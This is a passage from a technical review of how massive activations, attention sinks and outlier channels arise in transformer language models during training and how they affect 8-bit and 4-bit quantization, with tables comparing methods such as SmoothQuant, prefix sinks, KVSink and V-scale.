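| One scale per token | 5.47 | 6.22 | 5.30 | 11.20 | 11.47 |

In the Llama and Mistral models, a single scale does severe damage, and a separate scale for each token repairs almost all of it. A few extreme tokens would produce this pattern. OPT-6.7B, an older model from Meta, loses little even with a single scale, but separate token scales leave more than half of that loss, while SmoothQuant removes all of it. This suggests that persistent channels cause much of the damage in OPT, though Son and colleagues did not measure how much each kind of outlier contributed.

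It is less clear why SmoothQuant makes the Llama models worse. Massive activations also occur in fixed channels, so dividing those channels by a constant should help. The remaining damage may come from arrays that the method does not rescale, such as the input to the down-projection, but the experiment did not isolate their effect.

The outliers at sink tokens would hardly matter if separate token scales worked perfectly and added no delay. But the model has to compute these scales as it runs, which raised the time per generated token in Llama 3 8B from 48.7 to 51.8 milliseconds.

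### Outlier features that the chain does not predict

Sun, Chen and colleagues counted 10 outlier features in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B, and none of them shares a channel with a massive activation. This is the main difficulty for the common-cause claim. The counts include only channels that met the criterion from *LLM.int8()* on more than 90 of 100 texts.

The lack of overlap is not very surprising, because a massive activation cannot make its channel an outlier feature on its own. The criterion requires 6% of positions, and a massive activation at two tokens of a 4,096-token text covers only about 0.05%. The chain does not, however, explain why the 10 and 25 channels exist. They are large at many ordinary tokens, which idle heads do not use as sinks, so the need for a constant key would not lead a model to enlarge them.

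BERT fits the chain much better, because nearly all the outliers that Bondarenko and colleagues found in its late feed-forward outputs were on delimiters, the same tokens that idle heads attend to. Giving each token its own scale should therefore protect the words between them. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats BERT's outliers as largely the same phenomenon as massive activations. This may be too broad, since Kovaleva and colleagues identified BERT's outlier dimensions from normalization parameters, which apply to every token. The idea that idle heads cause quantization outliers comes from BERT, where the two occur together, and does not automatically extend to the channels that Dettmers and colleagues studied.

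An and colleagues offer what looks like a reply. They sort outliers into three types: activation outliers, in the residual stream and the input to the down-projection; weight outliers, in the down-projection matrix; and attention outliers, which are tokens that draw extreme attention. They then checked how well the types line up:

- The weight outliers matched the channels of both kinds of activation outlier in 100% of cases.
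- The two kinds of activation outlier fell on the same tokens in 100% of cases.
- The activation outliers in the residual stream fell on tokens with extreme attention in 95% of cases.

In Llama 2 7B, half of the activation outliers were on the first token and 40.5% were on full stops. An and colleagues conclude that a single process links outliers in the weights to those in the activations and then in the attention, and that softmax is its root cause. They retrained a GPT-2 model with a learned scaling factor on its attention output, and its perplexity after 8-bit rounding was 29.2, compared with 93.4 for the standard version.

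The alignment is good evidence for the links between the super weight, the massive activation and the sink. It does not answer the objection about outlier features, because An and colleagues count a value as an outlier only if it exceeds 1,000 times the average. In Llama 2 7B, where the median is 0.2, a channel with values of 6 or even 60 at every token would fall far short, so their taxonomy leaves out the channels that the objection is about.

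The 95% figure for attention outliers presumably rests on a cut-off lower than the threshold of 1,000 times the average. An and colleagues add up the attention each token receives from the whole text. Since every token gives out a total of 1, the average received is also 1, and a token would need a total above 1,000 to pass the threshold. The totals they plot for Llama 2 7B do not reach that level.

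### Persistent channels as a volume control

Qiu and colleagues propose a function for the persistent channels, which they call residual sinks. On their account, a large channel works with RMSNorm to turn down all the other channels of the same token. Let $r$ be the size of the outlier as a share of the vector's length, $\lambda_{\max}$ the largest learned factor after RMSNorm, and $\epsilon\lambda_{\max}$ the factor for the outlier channel. The length of the output then satisfies

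$$\frac{\lVert \mathrm{output} \rVert}{\sqrt{d}} \le \lambda_{\max}\sqrt{(1-r^2)+\epsilon^2 r^2}.$$

If $\epsilon$ is close to zero, the right-hand side is $0.44\,\lambda_{\max}$ when $r = 0.9$ and $0.14\,\lambda_{\max}$ when $r = 0.99$. A model can therefore control how strongly a token's other channels enter the next block by changing the size of one channel. A massive activation at a sink token is an extreme case that leaves almost nothing of the other channels.

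The learned factors fit this account. In a 24.6-billion-parameter model that Qiu and colleagues trained, channel 304 was persistently large. Its learned factor fell as low as 0.004, while most others stayed near 1. The channel changes the normalization but contributes almost nothing else. This resembles an attention sink, which receives a lot of attention but has a small value vector.

Qiu and colleagues also found persistent channels in models where they saw no massive activations. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses gated attention, which multiplies the attention output by a learned factor between 0 and 1. Its largest activation was only 38.5, yet channel 1572 was larger than all the others across tokens. GPT-OSS, an open model family from OpenAI with a learned sink built into each head, also had persistent channels.

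The two kinds of outlier can apparently occur in the same channel. In Qwen3-235B, channels 1806 and 1423 both exceed 1,000 at the first token, and channel 1423 is also large at most other tokens. The lack of overlap in Llama 2 therefore does not hold for every model.

To test the account, Qiu and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens each. The table shows some of the variants.

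| Variant | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, activations clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention and PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention and GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |
| Linear attention | 510 | 1.933 |
| Linear attention and GatedNorm | 110 | 1.929 |
| Pointwise function instead of RMSNorm | 73 | 2.216 |

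PreAffine multiplies each channel by a learned factor before RMSNorm, so a channel can dominate the normalization without being large in the residual stream. GatedNorm multiplies each channel after RMSNorm by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the token, so the model can scale down the normalized values directly. Both reduce the largest activation and slightly lower the loss. In the 24.6-billion-parameter model, both also removed the persistent channel.

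The linear attention model bears most directly on the common-cause claim. It has no softmax, so its heads do not need a sink. Qiu and colleagues report that massive activations disappeared from this model but persistent channels remained. Outlier features can therefore form without the need for a sink, which is the first step in the proposed causal chain.

The evidence that persistent channels serve as a volume control is weaker. The variant without RMSNorm has small activations and a much higher loss, but it trained stably only at a learning rate about a ninth of the baseline's. In a model with gated attention, clipping everything at 10 raised the loss by just 0.003, so these channels seem helpful but not essential. Qiu and colleagues say they did not investigate why a model needs this rescaling. Other researchers trace outlier channels partly to the optimizer, in which case the channels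 need not have any function.

The "unified view" in the title is also a weaker claim than the common-cause hypothesis. In both attention sinks and persistent channels, a large value rescales the others through a normalization, which is softmax for the sinks and RMSNorm for the channels. But gated attention weakens the sinks and leaves in place the persistent channels, which need a separate remedy.

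It is uncertain how much these channels contribute to rounding errors. If a channel is 200 times larger than usual and its learned factor is 0.004, it leaves the normalization at about 0.8 times the usual size, so an array rounded at that point has no outlier in that channel. When Qiu and colleagues used SmoothQuant to round weights and activations to 4 bits, the larger model with gated attention lost 1.5 points on average over 11 tests. With GatedNorm it lost 1.2, a small difference, although the loss on a multilingual mathematics test fell from 6.7 points to 3.7. With PreAffine it lost 2.8 even though the largest activation in the residual stream had been halved, so a lower peak there does not guarantee smaller rounding errors.

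### Holding the sink in a prefix

The link to quantization can be tested more directly by moving a trained model's massive activations out of the text without changing its weights. Tokens in the text do not develop massive activations if a suitable sink precedes them. Son and colleagues search for a prefix that acts as such a sink, store its keys and values, and place them before every input. The quantizer then handles only the text that follows.

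Their search builds the prefix one token at a time. It tries every token in the vocabulary and picks the one that most reduces the rounding error in a 512-token sample text. It keeps the token only if the error falls by at least half, and otherwise stops. A second stage trains the stored keys and values to improve predictions and reduce rounding error.

In Llama 2 7B, the prefix reduced the largest activation from 2,461 to 25.8 and hardly changed the median. In Mistral 7B, the largest activation fell from 352 to 3.5. Attention moved to the prefix, and the sinks within the text disappeared. The next table shows how the prefix affected perplexity with one fixed 8-bit scale per array.

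| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit, no prefix | 8-bit, with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.47 | 9,250 | 5.98 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.13 | 9,759 | 7.41 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.25 | 85.5 | 5.84 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 11.45 | 11.00 |
| BLOOM-7B | 11.37 | 11.93 | 11.50 |

Training the prefix is a confound because it can improve predictions regardless of quantization. With one scale per token, the 8-bit Llama 2 7B with a prefix had a perplexity of 5.37, lower than the 16-bit original's 5.47. But training accounts for little of the benefit. In Llama 3 8B, with one scale per array, recomputed for each input, average accuracy on seven tests was 58.9% without a prefix. The untrained prefix raised it to 67.8%, and training raised it to 68.7%, close to the 16-bit model's 68.8%.

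This is strong evidence that sink tokens cause most of the 8-bit damage in these models, because the intervention does not change the weights, yet the damage nearly disappears along with the massive activations. The intervention does not separate the effect of massive activations in the residual stream from that of the related outliers inside the feed-forward blocks, since the prefix removes the token that carries both.

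At 4 bits, with separate token scales and SmoothQuant, the prefix lowered the perplexity of Llama 3 8B from 130 to 29 and that of Mistral 7B from 18.6 to 12.5, but both remained far above their 16-bit values. Outlier features may cause some of the remaining error, as the arithmetic for a channel of size 6 suggests, but a 4-bit grid is so coarse that ordinary values also lose much of their precision.

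Rotation, another common remedy, multiplies each token's vector by a matrix that spreads large values over many channels. It suits persistent channels better than massive activations because it preserves the vector's length. A value of 2,622 spread evenly over 4,096 channels still leaves about 41 in each, some 200 times the median in Llama 2 7B. Rotation and a prefix should therefore complement each other. Adding the prefix to QuaRot, a 4-bit rotation method, lowered the perplexity of Llama 3 8B from 8.21 to 7.41.

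### Why sinks disrupt a quantized cache

Sink tokens also cause errors in the key-value cache, where a model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. The sinks' entries there are unusually small, but Su and Yuan argue that they still widen the range the quantization grid has to cover.

Suppose ordinary keys lie between 8 and 12 in some channel and the sink's key is near 0. A 2-bit grid has four levels, so its step is about 1.3 if it covers only the ordinary keys and 4 if it also includes the sink. A small value can therefore increase the quantization step just as a large one can, because it is far from the other values.

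Su and Yuan measured the quantization error in Llama 2 7B with and without the sink tokens. With fixed 4-bit scales calibrated in advance, leaving out the sinks reduced the squared error by 81% for keys and 68% for values. When each token had its own scale, computed as the model ran, the sinks did not affect other tokens. The short-key explanation is less convincing for the fixed scales, because a short key widens the range only if some of its entries fall outside the range of the other tokens' entries, and a key can be short without having such entries.

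Their method, KVSink, uses massive activations to find the sinks. It reads one fixed channel just after the massive activations appear, picks the few tokens with the largest values and keeps their keys and values at full precision. They added it to KVQuant, an existing 2-bit method that already protects the first token. With five protected tokens, perplexity on Wikipedia text changed as follows:

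| Model | 16-bit cache | KVQuant | KVQuant with KVSink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.12 | 7.46 | 6.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4.57 | 16.26 | 5.10 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.75 | 7.31 | 6.77 |

The large gain in Llama 2 13B is puzzling, because Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations only at the first token of that model, which KVQuant already protects. The results for Llama 2 70B are easier to explain, because that model also has massive activations at later tokens. With a 4-bit cache, protecting the first five tokens gave a perplexity of 59.5, while protecting five tokens chosen by their activations brought perplexity within about 2.5 of the 16-bit value.

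These results support the association between massive activations and sinks, since one predicts where the other will be. But the cache errors come from the sinks' unusual keys and values, not directly from the massive activations, which are in the residual stream. The proposed chain therefore leads to quantization errors in two ways, and a method that only shrinks the massive activations might not fix the cache errors.

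### Maximum activations in recent models

Most of this evidence comes from models released by 2024. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measured activations in 24 more recent models from eight families, using 5,000 texts averaging about 3,900 tokens. Massive activations are still common, and 20 of the 24 models met the criterion that Sun, Chen and colleagues proposed. In 22 of the 24, the largest value was in the residual stream.

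The peaks range from about 10² in the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 696,320 in Gemma 3 27B. Larger models within a family usually have higher peaks, but the differences between families are much greater. In Ling-mini, the peak also grew during training, from 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion.

Chen, Tian and colleagues recommend that developers report the peak as a guide to quantization. The peak alone can mislead, because rounding depends on its ratio to the other values. When all values share one 8-bit scale, a value rounds to zero if the peak is more than 254 times larger. The final column below shows the ratio of the peak to the 99th percentile, calculated from their measurements.

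| Model | Largest value | Top 1% begins at | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13,248 | 3.94 | 3,400 |
| Qwen3 32B | 35,328 | 11.7 | 3,000 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | 0.348 | 4,300 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 956 | 12.1 | 79 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1,656 | 16.4 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 696,320 | 602 | 1,200 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 48.3 | 890 |

Gemma 3 27B has by far the largest peak, but its other values are large too, so its ratio is lower than Qwen2.5 7B's. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward parameters. Its ratio is higher than Qwen3 32B's, so by this measure it would be no easier to round, even though its peak is 23 times lower. Chen, Tian and colleagues present that difference in peaks as one of the clearest architectural contrasts in their survey. Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 2 9B are the only models in the table whose top 1% would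 not round to zero.

In eight models, Chen, Tian and colleagues also rounded the layer with the highest peak to 8 bits and measured the ratio of signal power to error power. The smallest Qwen3.5 model scored 29.1 decibels, while most models with medium or high peaks scored between 10 and 14. Clipping the largest 0.1% of values reduced those scores to between 0.2 and 0.4 decibels, so the error had over 90% of the signal's power.

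This measure is a poor predictor of how well a quantized model would work, because massive activations make up so much of the signal. In the Llama 2 7B example at the start of this section, the four massive activations account for well over 90% of the total power. A grid that preserved them and erased nearly everything else would score well, and one that clipped them would score badly even if it preserved the ordinary values. The scores confirm that the peak affects the choice of scale, but perplexity after rounding is better evidence of harm.

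The survey also conflicts with Qiu and colleagues, who saw no massive activations in GPT-OSS and attributed this to the model's built-in sinks. Chen, Tian and colleagues found a peak of 43,008 in the 20-billion-parameter version, about 7,000 times the median at the same token. Activations in this version rise sharply and then stay high through many layers, as massive activations typically do. The two groups may have studied different versions, and Qiu and colleagues averaged activations over all layers before plotting them. Until someone measures both versions on the same texts, GPT-OSS is weak evidence that a built-in sink prevents massive activations.

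## How training produces the outliers

Bondarenko and colleagues suggested that gradient descent keeps enlarging the outliers because softmax never outputs an exact zero. This is correct for the attention logits but explains activations in the thousands poorly, because normalization removes most of their magnitude before they reach an attention head. In 2026, researchers looked for the rest of the explanation in backpropagated gradients, weight decay and the optimizer.

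### A pull that never reaches zero

Suppose an idle head should output zero. It gives a share $p$ of its attention to a sink whose value vector is zero, and the rest to tokens whose values average to $u$. Its output is then $(1-p)u$. If the loss is half the squared length of this output, its derivative with respect to the sink's logit $z$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z} = -p\,(1-p)^2\,\lVert u\rVert^2 .$$

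The derivative is negative for every finite gap, so gradient descent always raises the sink's logit further. But the derivative's magnitude falls quickly as the sink's share grows, and is about 90 times smaller at 99% than at 90%. Going from 99% to 99.9% requires only 2.3 more units of logit, yet plain gradient descent takes about 100 times as many steps to get there as it took to reach 99%.

Most of the training runs described below use AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer with weight decay, rather than plain gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's gradient by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. A tiny gradient that keeps the same sign can therefore move a weight about as fast as a large one, although random variation between batches reduces the effect. Weight decay counteracts growth in the weights by shrinking each one by a small fraction at every step.

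This explains why the logit gap grows, but not why the massive activation does. Because of RMSNorm, enlarging an activation that already dominates its vector hardly changes the key, so further growth should stop improving the logit long before the activation reaches several thousand.

### Learning rate, weight decay and the timing of sinks

Gu and colleagues trained Llama-type models with about 60 million parameters, not counting the embeddings. Attention sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000, after one to two billion tokens, and became more pronounced as training went on. Smaller learning rates delayed the sinks and left fewer at the end, even when the researchers added steps to compensate. With too little training data, the models overfitted and had no sinks.

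Weight decay had a less regular effect. The sink ratio was 15.2% without it, 18.2% at the usual coefficient of 0.1 and 41.1% at 0.5, then fell to 6.1% at 2.0 and almost zero at 5.0, settings strong enough to ruin the model. Validation loss was also worse at 0.5 than without decay (3.80 against 3.72), so the increase in sinks did not come from better predictions. The increase fits the argument by Súkeník and colleagues that penalizing large weights favors sinks over diagonal attention.

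Sun, Canziani and colleagues varied the training settings of their 7-billion-parameter baseline and also measured massive activations. In the table, $\beta_2$ is the Adam setting for how many past steps count towards a weight's typical gradient, roughly 10 steps when $\beta_2$ is 0.9 and 1,000 when it is 0.999.

| Change to the baseline | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
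| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Learning rate × ¼ | 11.8 | 18.6% | 1,447 |
| Learning rate × ½ | 10.7 | 31.8% | 2,251 |
| Learning rate × 2 | 10.0 | 51.5% | 3,773 |
| Learning rate × 4 | 10.2 | 39.2% | 2,723 |
| Learning rate not lowered over time | 10.7 | 56.8% | 2,870 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| $\beta_2$ of 0.9 instead of 0.95 | 10.1 | 49.0% | 2,832 |
| $\beta_2$ of 0.999 | 10.7 | 20.9% | 1,855 |
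| Twice the training tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |

Sun, Canziani and colleagues regard the sink ratio as a sign of how well the optimization went, and they find that the size of massive activations is largely independent of both sinks and perplexity.

The first conclusion has exceptions. The paper counts keeping the learning rate high as a favorable setting because it raised the sink ratio, but it also worsened perplexity from 10.1 to 10.7. The weight decay results of Gu and colleagues are also evidence against this conclusion. The second conclusion is too strong for the learning rate, which moves sinks and activations in the same direction, but it holds for weight decay and training length. Removing weight decay more than tripled the largest activation and lowered the sink ratio, while doubling the training tokens halved the largest activation and raised the sink ratio to the highest value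 in the table.

These results rule out a single cause that sets the strength of both, but a single cause could still explain why both exist. Every model in the table has activations well above the level at which normalization makes further growth almost irrelevant to the key, so the sink could still depend on having a massive activation without depending on its exact size. The size matters a great deal for quantization, because a single 8-bit scale for an array holding these activations would have a step of about 30 in the baseline and about 97 without weight decay. The common-cause account therefore needs a separate explanation of what sets the size.

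### Gradients that pile up at the sink

Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) argue in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* that the attention sink forms first during training and the massive activation develops in response, the reverse of the order usually assumed. In the forward pass, normalization removes the size of a token's vector from the next block's input, but in the backward pass that size controls how much gradient gets through.

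It begins with the attention weights, which also carry gradients back. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to a head's output at token $t$. The gradient that reaches the value vector of token $s$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v_s} = \sum_{t \ge s} \alpha_{ts}\, g_t .$$

During backpropagation, gradient flows from each token to the tokens it attended to, in proportion to its attention weights. In a left-to-right model, every later token can attend to the first one, so a sink there collects gradients from the whole text. If 2,048 tokens each place 90% of their attention on the sink, those weights add up to about 1,843. If the tokens' gradients are equal in length and point the same way, the sink's value receives about 1,843 times as much gradient as one token supplies. If they are equal in length but point in unrelated directions, it receives about 41 times as much.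 Chen, Lin and Yao call this concentration a gradient sink.

They measured this excess as the length of the gradient at the first token's normalized vector, divided by the average length for the next 31 tokens. The median over layers was typically between 10 and 100, both in models they trained and in Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B. The gradients for these four published models were computed on new text after training had ended, so they may differ from those that shaped the weights. Most of the excess came through the value vectors and a smaller part through the keys. The first token's query receives no gradient because that token's attention weight on itself is always 1.

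The gradient then passes back through RMSNorm. If $\hat h$ is the normalized vector, $\gamma_{\max}$ the largest learned scale in magnitude and $\mathrm{rms}(h) = \lVert h\rVert/\sqrt{d}$, then

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h}\right\rVert \le \frac{\gamma_{\max}}{\mathrm{rms}(h)}\left\lVert \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \hat h}\right\rVert .$$

RMSNorm keeps only a vector's direction, and a change of fixed size turns a long vector less than a short one. In the earlier example with channels of 2,500 and 1,500, the two huge values raise the root mean square from 0.2 to 45.6, which lowers the limit on how much gradient RMSNorm can pass back by a factor of 228. A massive activation can therefore offset a gradient sink. Measurements are consistent with this. The attention block amplified gradients most at the first token, and RMSNorm also shrank them most there. The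 gradient in the residual stream was usually almost as large after an attention block as before it.

This shows that a long vector would be useful for stable training, but not how training produces one. Gradient descent lowers the loss, and the loss has no term that favors small gradients. RMSNorm also removes the effect of a vector's length, so the gradient passed back through it is almost exactly perpendicular to the vector and gives no direct signal to lengthen it. Training could still lengthen the vector indirectly, because a perpendicular step always makes a vector longer. Large gradients could therefore lengthen the sink's vector until its length makes them small. The paper's theorem gives a length that is sufficient to keep the gradient below a chosen level, but it doesn't establish how training reaches that length, so the causal case rests on an experiment.

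### The V-scale test

If massive activations are a response to gradient pressure, relieving the pressure in another way should make them smaller without removing the sinks. Chen, Lin and Yao did this with V-scale, which rescales every value vector before the head averages them:

$$\hat v = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2 + C}\, v .$$

The constant $C$ starts at the typical squared length of a value vector, and each head then learns its own $C$. V-scale leaves long value vectors almost unchanged. It shrinks a vector with $\lVert v\rVert^2 = 0.01\,C$ to about 1% of its length and passes back only 1% to 3% of the gradient, depending on direction. Since sink tokens usually have short value vectors, V-scale mainly affects them. It does not directly alter queries or keys.

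In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, V-scale lowered the median gradient-sink ratio from 40.3 to 5.6. Attention sinks remained and became slightly stronger in several layers. The first token's residual-stream vector was clearly shorter, as were the feed-forward outputs that normally produce the massive activations. A model with 1 billion parameters gave the same result. Chen, Lin and Yao measured the lengths of whole vectors, but massive activations occur in individual channels, so the evidence about them is slightly indirect.

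V-scale also changes the forward pass. It shrinks values that are already short, which makes it easier for a head to output nothing, so the model might no longer need a massive activation to keep the sink's value small. To rule out this explanation, Chen, Lin and Yao trained a control that used the original values in the forward pass and applied V-scale only to the gradients. The first token's vector shrank by a similar amount, and many sinks remained.

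The control shows that gradients on the value path drive the growth of massive activations, but not why. The gradient-sink account is that the activation grows because the gradient is too large. The activation could instead grow because the same gradient carries the training signal that shapes the sink's value vector, and a massive activation is one way to make that vector short and constant. Weakening the gradient would also weaken this signal, so the activation would shrink under either explanation. A training run that reduced the gradient at the sink somewhere other than the value path would help distinguish the two explanations.

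V-scale provides a pair of models useful for studying the link to quantization, because both have strong sinks but only one has large massive activations. Chen, Lin and Yao rounded the weights and activations of their 1-billion-parameter models to 8 bits. In the table, "retrieval" is the accuracy of finding one of several facts hidden in a 2,048-token text.

| Precision | Perplexity, standard | Perplexity, V-scale | Retrieval, standard | Retrieval, V-scale |
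|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 22.84 | 22.83 | 65.0% | 71.6% |
| 8-bit, one scale per token | 23.16 | 23.04 | 63.4% | 66.9% |
| 8-bit, one fixed scale per array | 33.55 | 25.46 | 2.8% | 56.0% |
| The same, only at the down-projections | 32.94 | 25.21 | 3.4% | 56.8% |

With one fixed scale, the standard model loses nearly all its retrieval ability, while the V-scale model keeps most of it. Attention sinks alone evidently do not cause the damage, nearly all of which arises at the input to the down-projections, where An and colleagues found values up to a thousand times the average in the step-up block. Retrieval still drops by more than 15 points with V-scale, so it does not make coarse rounding safe.

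### Birth, growth and consolidation of a massive activation

The gradient-sink theorem gives a minimum length for the sink's vector but no maximum, so it does not explain why the vector stops growing. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos studied this question in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (October 2026). They trained three models with 51, 203 and 380 million parameters, saving checkpoints every 500 steps. They also examined published checkpoints of the Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

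Small models rarely reach the usual thresholds for a massive activation, so the study follows the largest channel at the sink token, in the layer where that channel stands out most from the median. In one layer of the 51-million-parameter model, the ratio of this activation to the median rose to only about 400. The ratio kept rising after the activation peaked near step 20,000, because the median fell faster. A threshold based on this ratio can therefore make a shrinking activation appear to be growing.

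Which channel becomes an outlier depends on chance. With the same architecture and data but a different random seed, the largest channel of the 51-million-parameter model was 263 instead of 207. Three training runs of Pythia 410M had no channel in common among their top three. Within a run, the largest channels are established early. The final top three channels of Pythia 410M were the three largest from about step 4,000 of 143,000 onward.

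McClendon and colleagues tested what limits growth by resuming training of the smallest model from a checkpoint near the peak, with and without weight decay. Both copies used the same batches for 8,000 steps. The median activation kept rising without decay, but fell by 11% with decay and a constant learning rate. The massive activation, however, levelled off at a constant learning rate instead of declining.

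A second experiment bears more directly on massive activations. McClendon and colleagues used decay coefficients $\lambda$ of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Stronger decay made the massive activation peak earlier and lower, with a height roughly proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, so quadrupling the coefficient halves the peak. They explain this as a balance. Let $w$ be the weights that write to the channel, and $\tilde g$ their gradient after Adam's scaling. The weights grow as long as

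$$-\frac{\langle w, \tilde g\rangle}{\lVert w\rVert^2} > \lambda ,$$

and the peak comes when the two sides are equal. To obtain the square root, the optimizer's push must weaken in inverse proportion to the activation's size. McClendon and colleagues inferred that rate from the same four runs, so the square root is a fit and not an independent prediction. The balance does agree with the much larger activation that Sun, Canziani and colleagues found without weight decay.

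It does not explain the decline after the peak. At a coefficient of 0.1, the writing weights continued to grow in length, from 10.8 to 11.5, while the activation produced per unit of weight fell from 4.2 to 3.2. McClendon and colleagues do not know why the activation per unit of weight fell.

They also tested whether training regulates one channel or the whole vector. In one copy of the model, they doubled the weights that write the massive activation. In another, they scaled up the 16 largest channels together, enough to give the sink's vector the same length as in the first copy. After 300 more steps, training had removed 73% of the excess length in the first copy and 71% in the second, although the first change had distorted the vector's direction 11 times as much. Training seems to correct the vector's length, as the gradient-sink account would predict.

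A direct check of the gradient formula is less informative. When McClendon and colleagues removed large channels one at a time, the product of the gradient at the sink and the root mean square stayed between 0.89 and 0.95. But removing the massive activation changed the root mean square by only about 5%, too little to test the formula over a useful range.

Long training concentrates the sink's vector into fewer channels. Between steps 16,000 and 143,000 of Pythia 410M, the top three channels' share of its squared length rose from 55% to 99%, mainly because these channels grew while the middle-ranked ones shrank. At step 16,000, the channels could still partly substitute for one another. Removing any one of the top three lowered the average attention to the first token by at most 0.015, but removing all three lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects. A sink can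 thus depend on many moderately large channels at first, and the few isolated, extremely large channels that define massive activations develop later.

### Why the outliers lie along single channels

Nothing described so far explains why the length of the sink token's vector is concentrated in individual channels. If an engineer rotated the residual stream and adjusted every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would compute the same outputs, apart from small effects of the normalization. The weight decay penalty would also stay the same, because a rotation preserves the sum of the squared weights. A long vector spread over thousands of channels should therefore work just as well.

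Adam is not indifferent, because it scales each weight separately:

$$w_c \leftarrow w_c - \eta\,\frac{m_c}{\sqrt{v_c}+\epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m_c$ the running average of the weight's gradient, $v_c$ the running average of the squared gradient, and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant. Take two weights with constant gradients of 1 and 0.01. Adam moves both by the same amount. If the axes are first rotated by 45 degrees, the gradients become 0.70 and 0.71, and Adam again takes equal steps along both. Rotated back, this moves the first weight by 1.4 times the usual step and the second not at all. Plain gradient descent would take the same step in either set of axes.

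In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), Elhage, Lasenby and Olah identified Adam's separate scaling of each weight as the likely source of channel-aligned outliers. According to McClendon and colleagues, the paper reached this conclusion by ruling out LayerNorm and limited numerical precision. McClendon and colleagues also measured the gradients that sustain the large channels in Pythia 410M. The raw gradients were about 0.0001 on the scale of the inequality above, far below the decay coefficient of 0.01. After Adam's scaling they exceeded the coefficient, while those for randomly chosen channels stayed near zero. They reconstructed the scaling from 200 batches of Wikipedia text, so it only approximates the original optimizer's state. The measurement also did not distinguish the channels that survived from those that later collapsed.

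*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduces OrthoAdam, an optimizer meant to prevent outliers. It rotates the gradients, applies Adam's scaling in the rotated axes and rotates the result back, so that the scaling no longer favors the model's own channels. The paper combines OrthoAdam with a modified softmax aimed at attention sinks, treating outliers and sinks as having different causes. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), cited by McClendon and colleagues, replaced Adam with an optimizer chosen because it doesn't favor particular axes, and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens without the usual outliers.

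The optimizer account and the no-op account mostly explain different properties. The need for a sink can explain why one token has a long, constant vector, and Adam can explain why that vector is hard to quantize. If training spread the sink's vector from the earlier example evenly over all 4,096 channels, each would hold about 46. The vector would be just as long and constant, its key could attract the same attention, and RMSNorm would shrink its gradients as much as before. But no value would reach 100, so the model would have no massive activations by the usual definition, and the 8-bit step for the residual stream would fall from about 20 to 0.36.

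The two accounts overlap in explaining how large the outliers become, because Adam's scaling also helps determine how far the weights grow before weight decay stops them. Adam may also help explain outlier features, the channels that are large at many tokens, which the no-op account does not cover. Its scaling could explain why the large values are concentrated in single channels, even in models without softmax attention, but not why the model needs large values there at all.

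## Changing the architecture: explicit biases and attention that need not sum to one

If models develop massive activations because their attention heads lack a bias, then giving every head a bias should make massive activations unnecessary. This prediction is about what training produces, so testing it requires training new models instead of editing existing ones. Researchers have added the bias in several forms. They have also replaced softmax with functions whose weights need not sum to one, which should remove the need for a bias.

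### A learned key and value in every head

Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each head an extra key $k'$ and an extra value $v'$. Both are learned parameters, and the head treats them as one more token that every query can see. If $s_{tj}$ is the ordinary score that token $t$ gives token $j$, the head's output becomes

$$o_t=\frac{\sum_{j\le t}e^{s_{tj}}\,v_j+e^{s'_t}\,v'}{\sum_{j\le t}e^{s_{tj}}+e^{s'_t}},\qquad s'_t=\frac{q_t\cdot k'}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}.$$

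The added slot exists only inside the head and never enters the residual stream. Several other designs are special cases or close relatives of this formula. They differ in the score and the value that they give the slot:

| Design | Score of the added slot | Value of the added slot |
|---|---|---|
| Key-value bias | Depends on the query, through a learned key | Learned vector |
| Key bias | Depends on the query, through a learned key | Zero |
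| Sink logit | One learned number per head | Zero |
| Softmax-off-by-one | Zero | Zero |

Sun, Chen and colleagues trained three versions of GPT-2 for 50,000 steps each: a standard model, one with a learned sink token at the start of every training text, and one with key-value biases. All three reached the same validation score of 3.04. The paper calls this perplexity, but it is presumably the loss, which would make the perplexity about 21. The standard model and the model with a sink token both developed massive activations. In the model with key-value biases, the largest activations grew only gradually with depth, and most of the attention went to the added key-value pair, even in the earliest layers.

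### Why a sink token only moves the massive activation

Adding a learned sink token moves the massive activation to that token rather than removing it, even though the token also looks like an explicit bias. The token has the same input vector in every text, so its keys and values are constant even without a massive activation.

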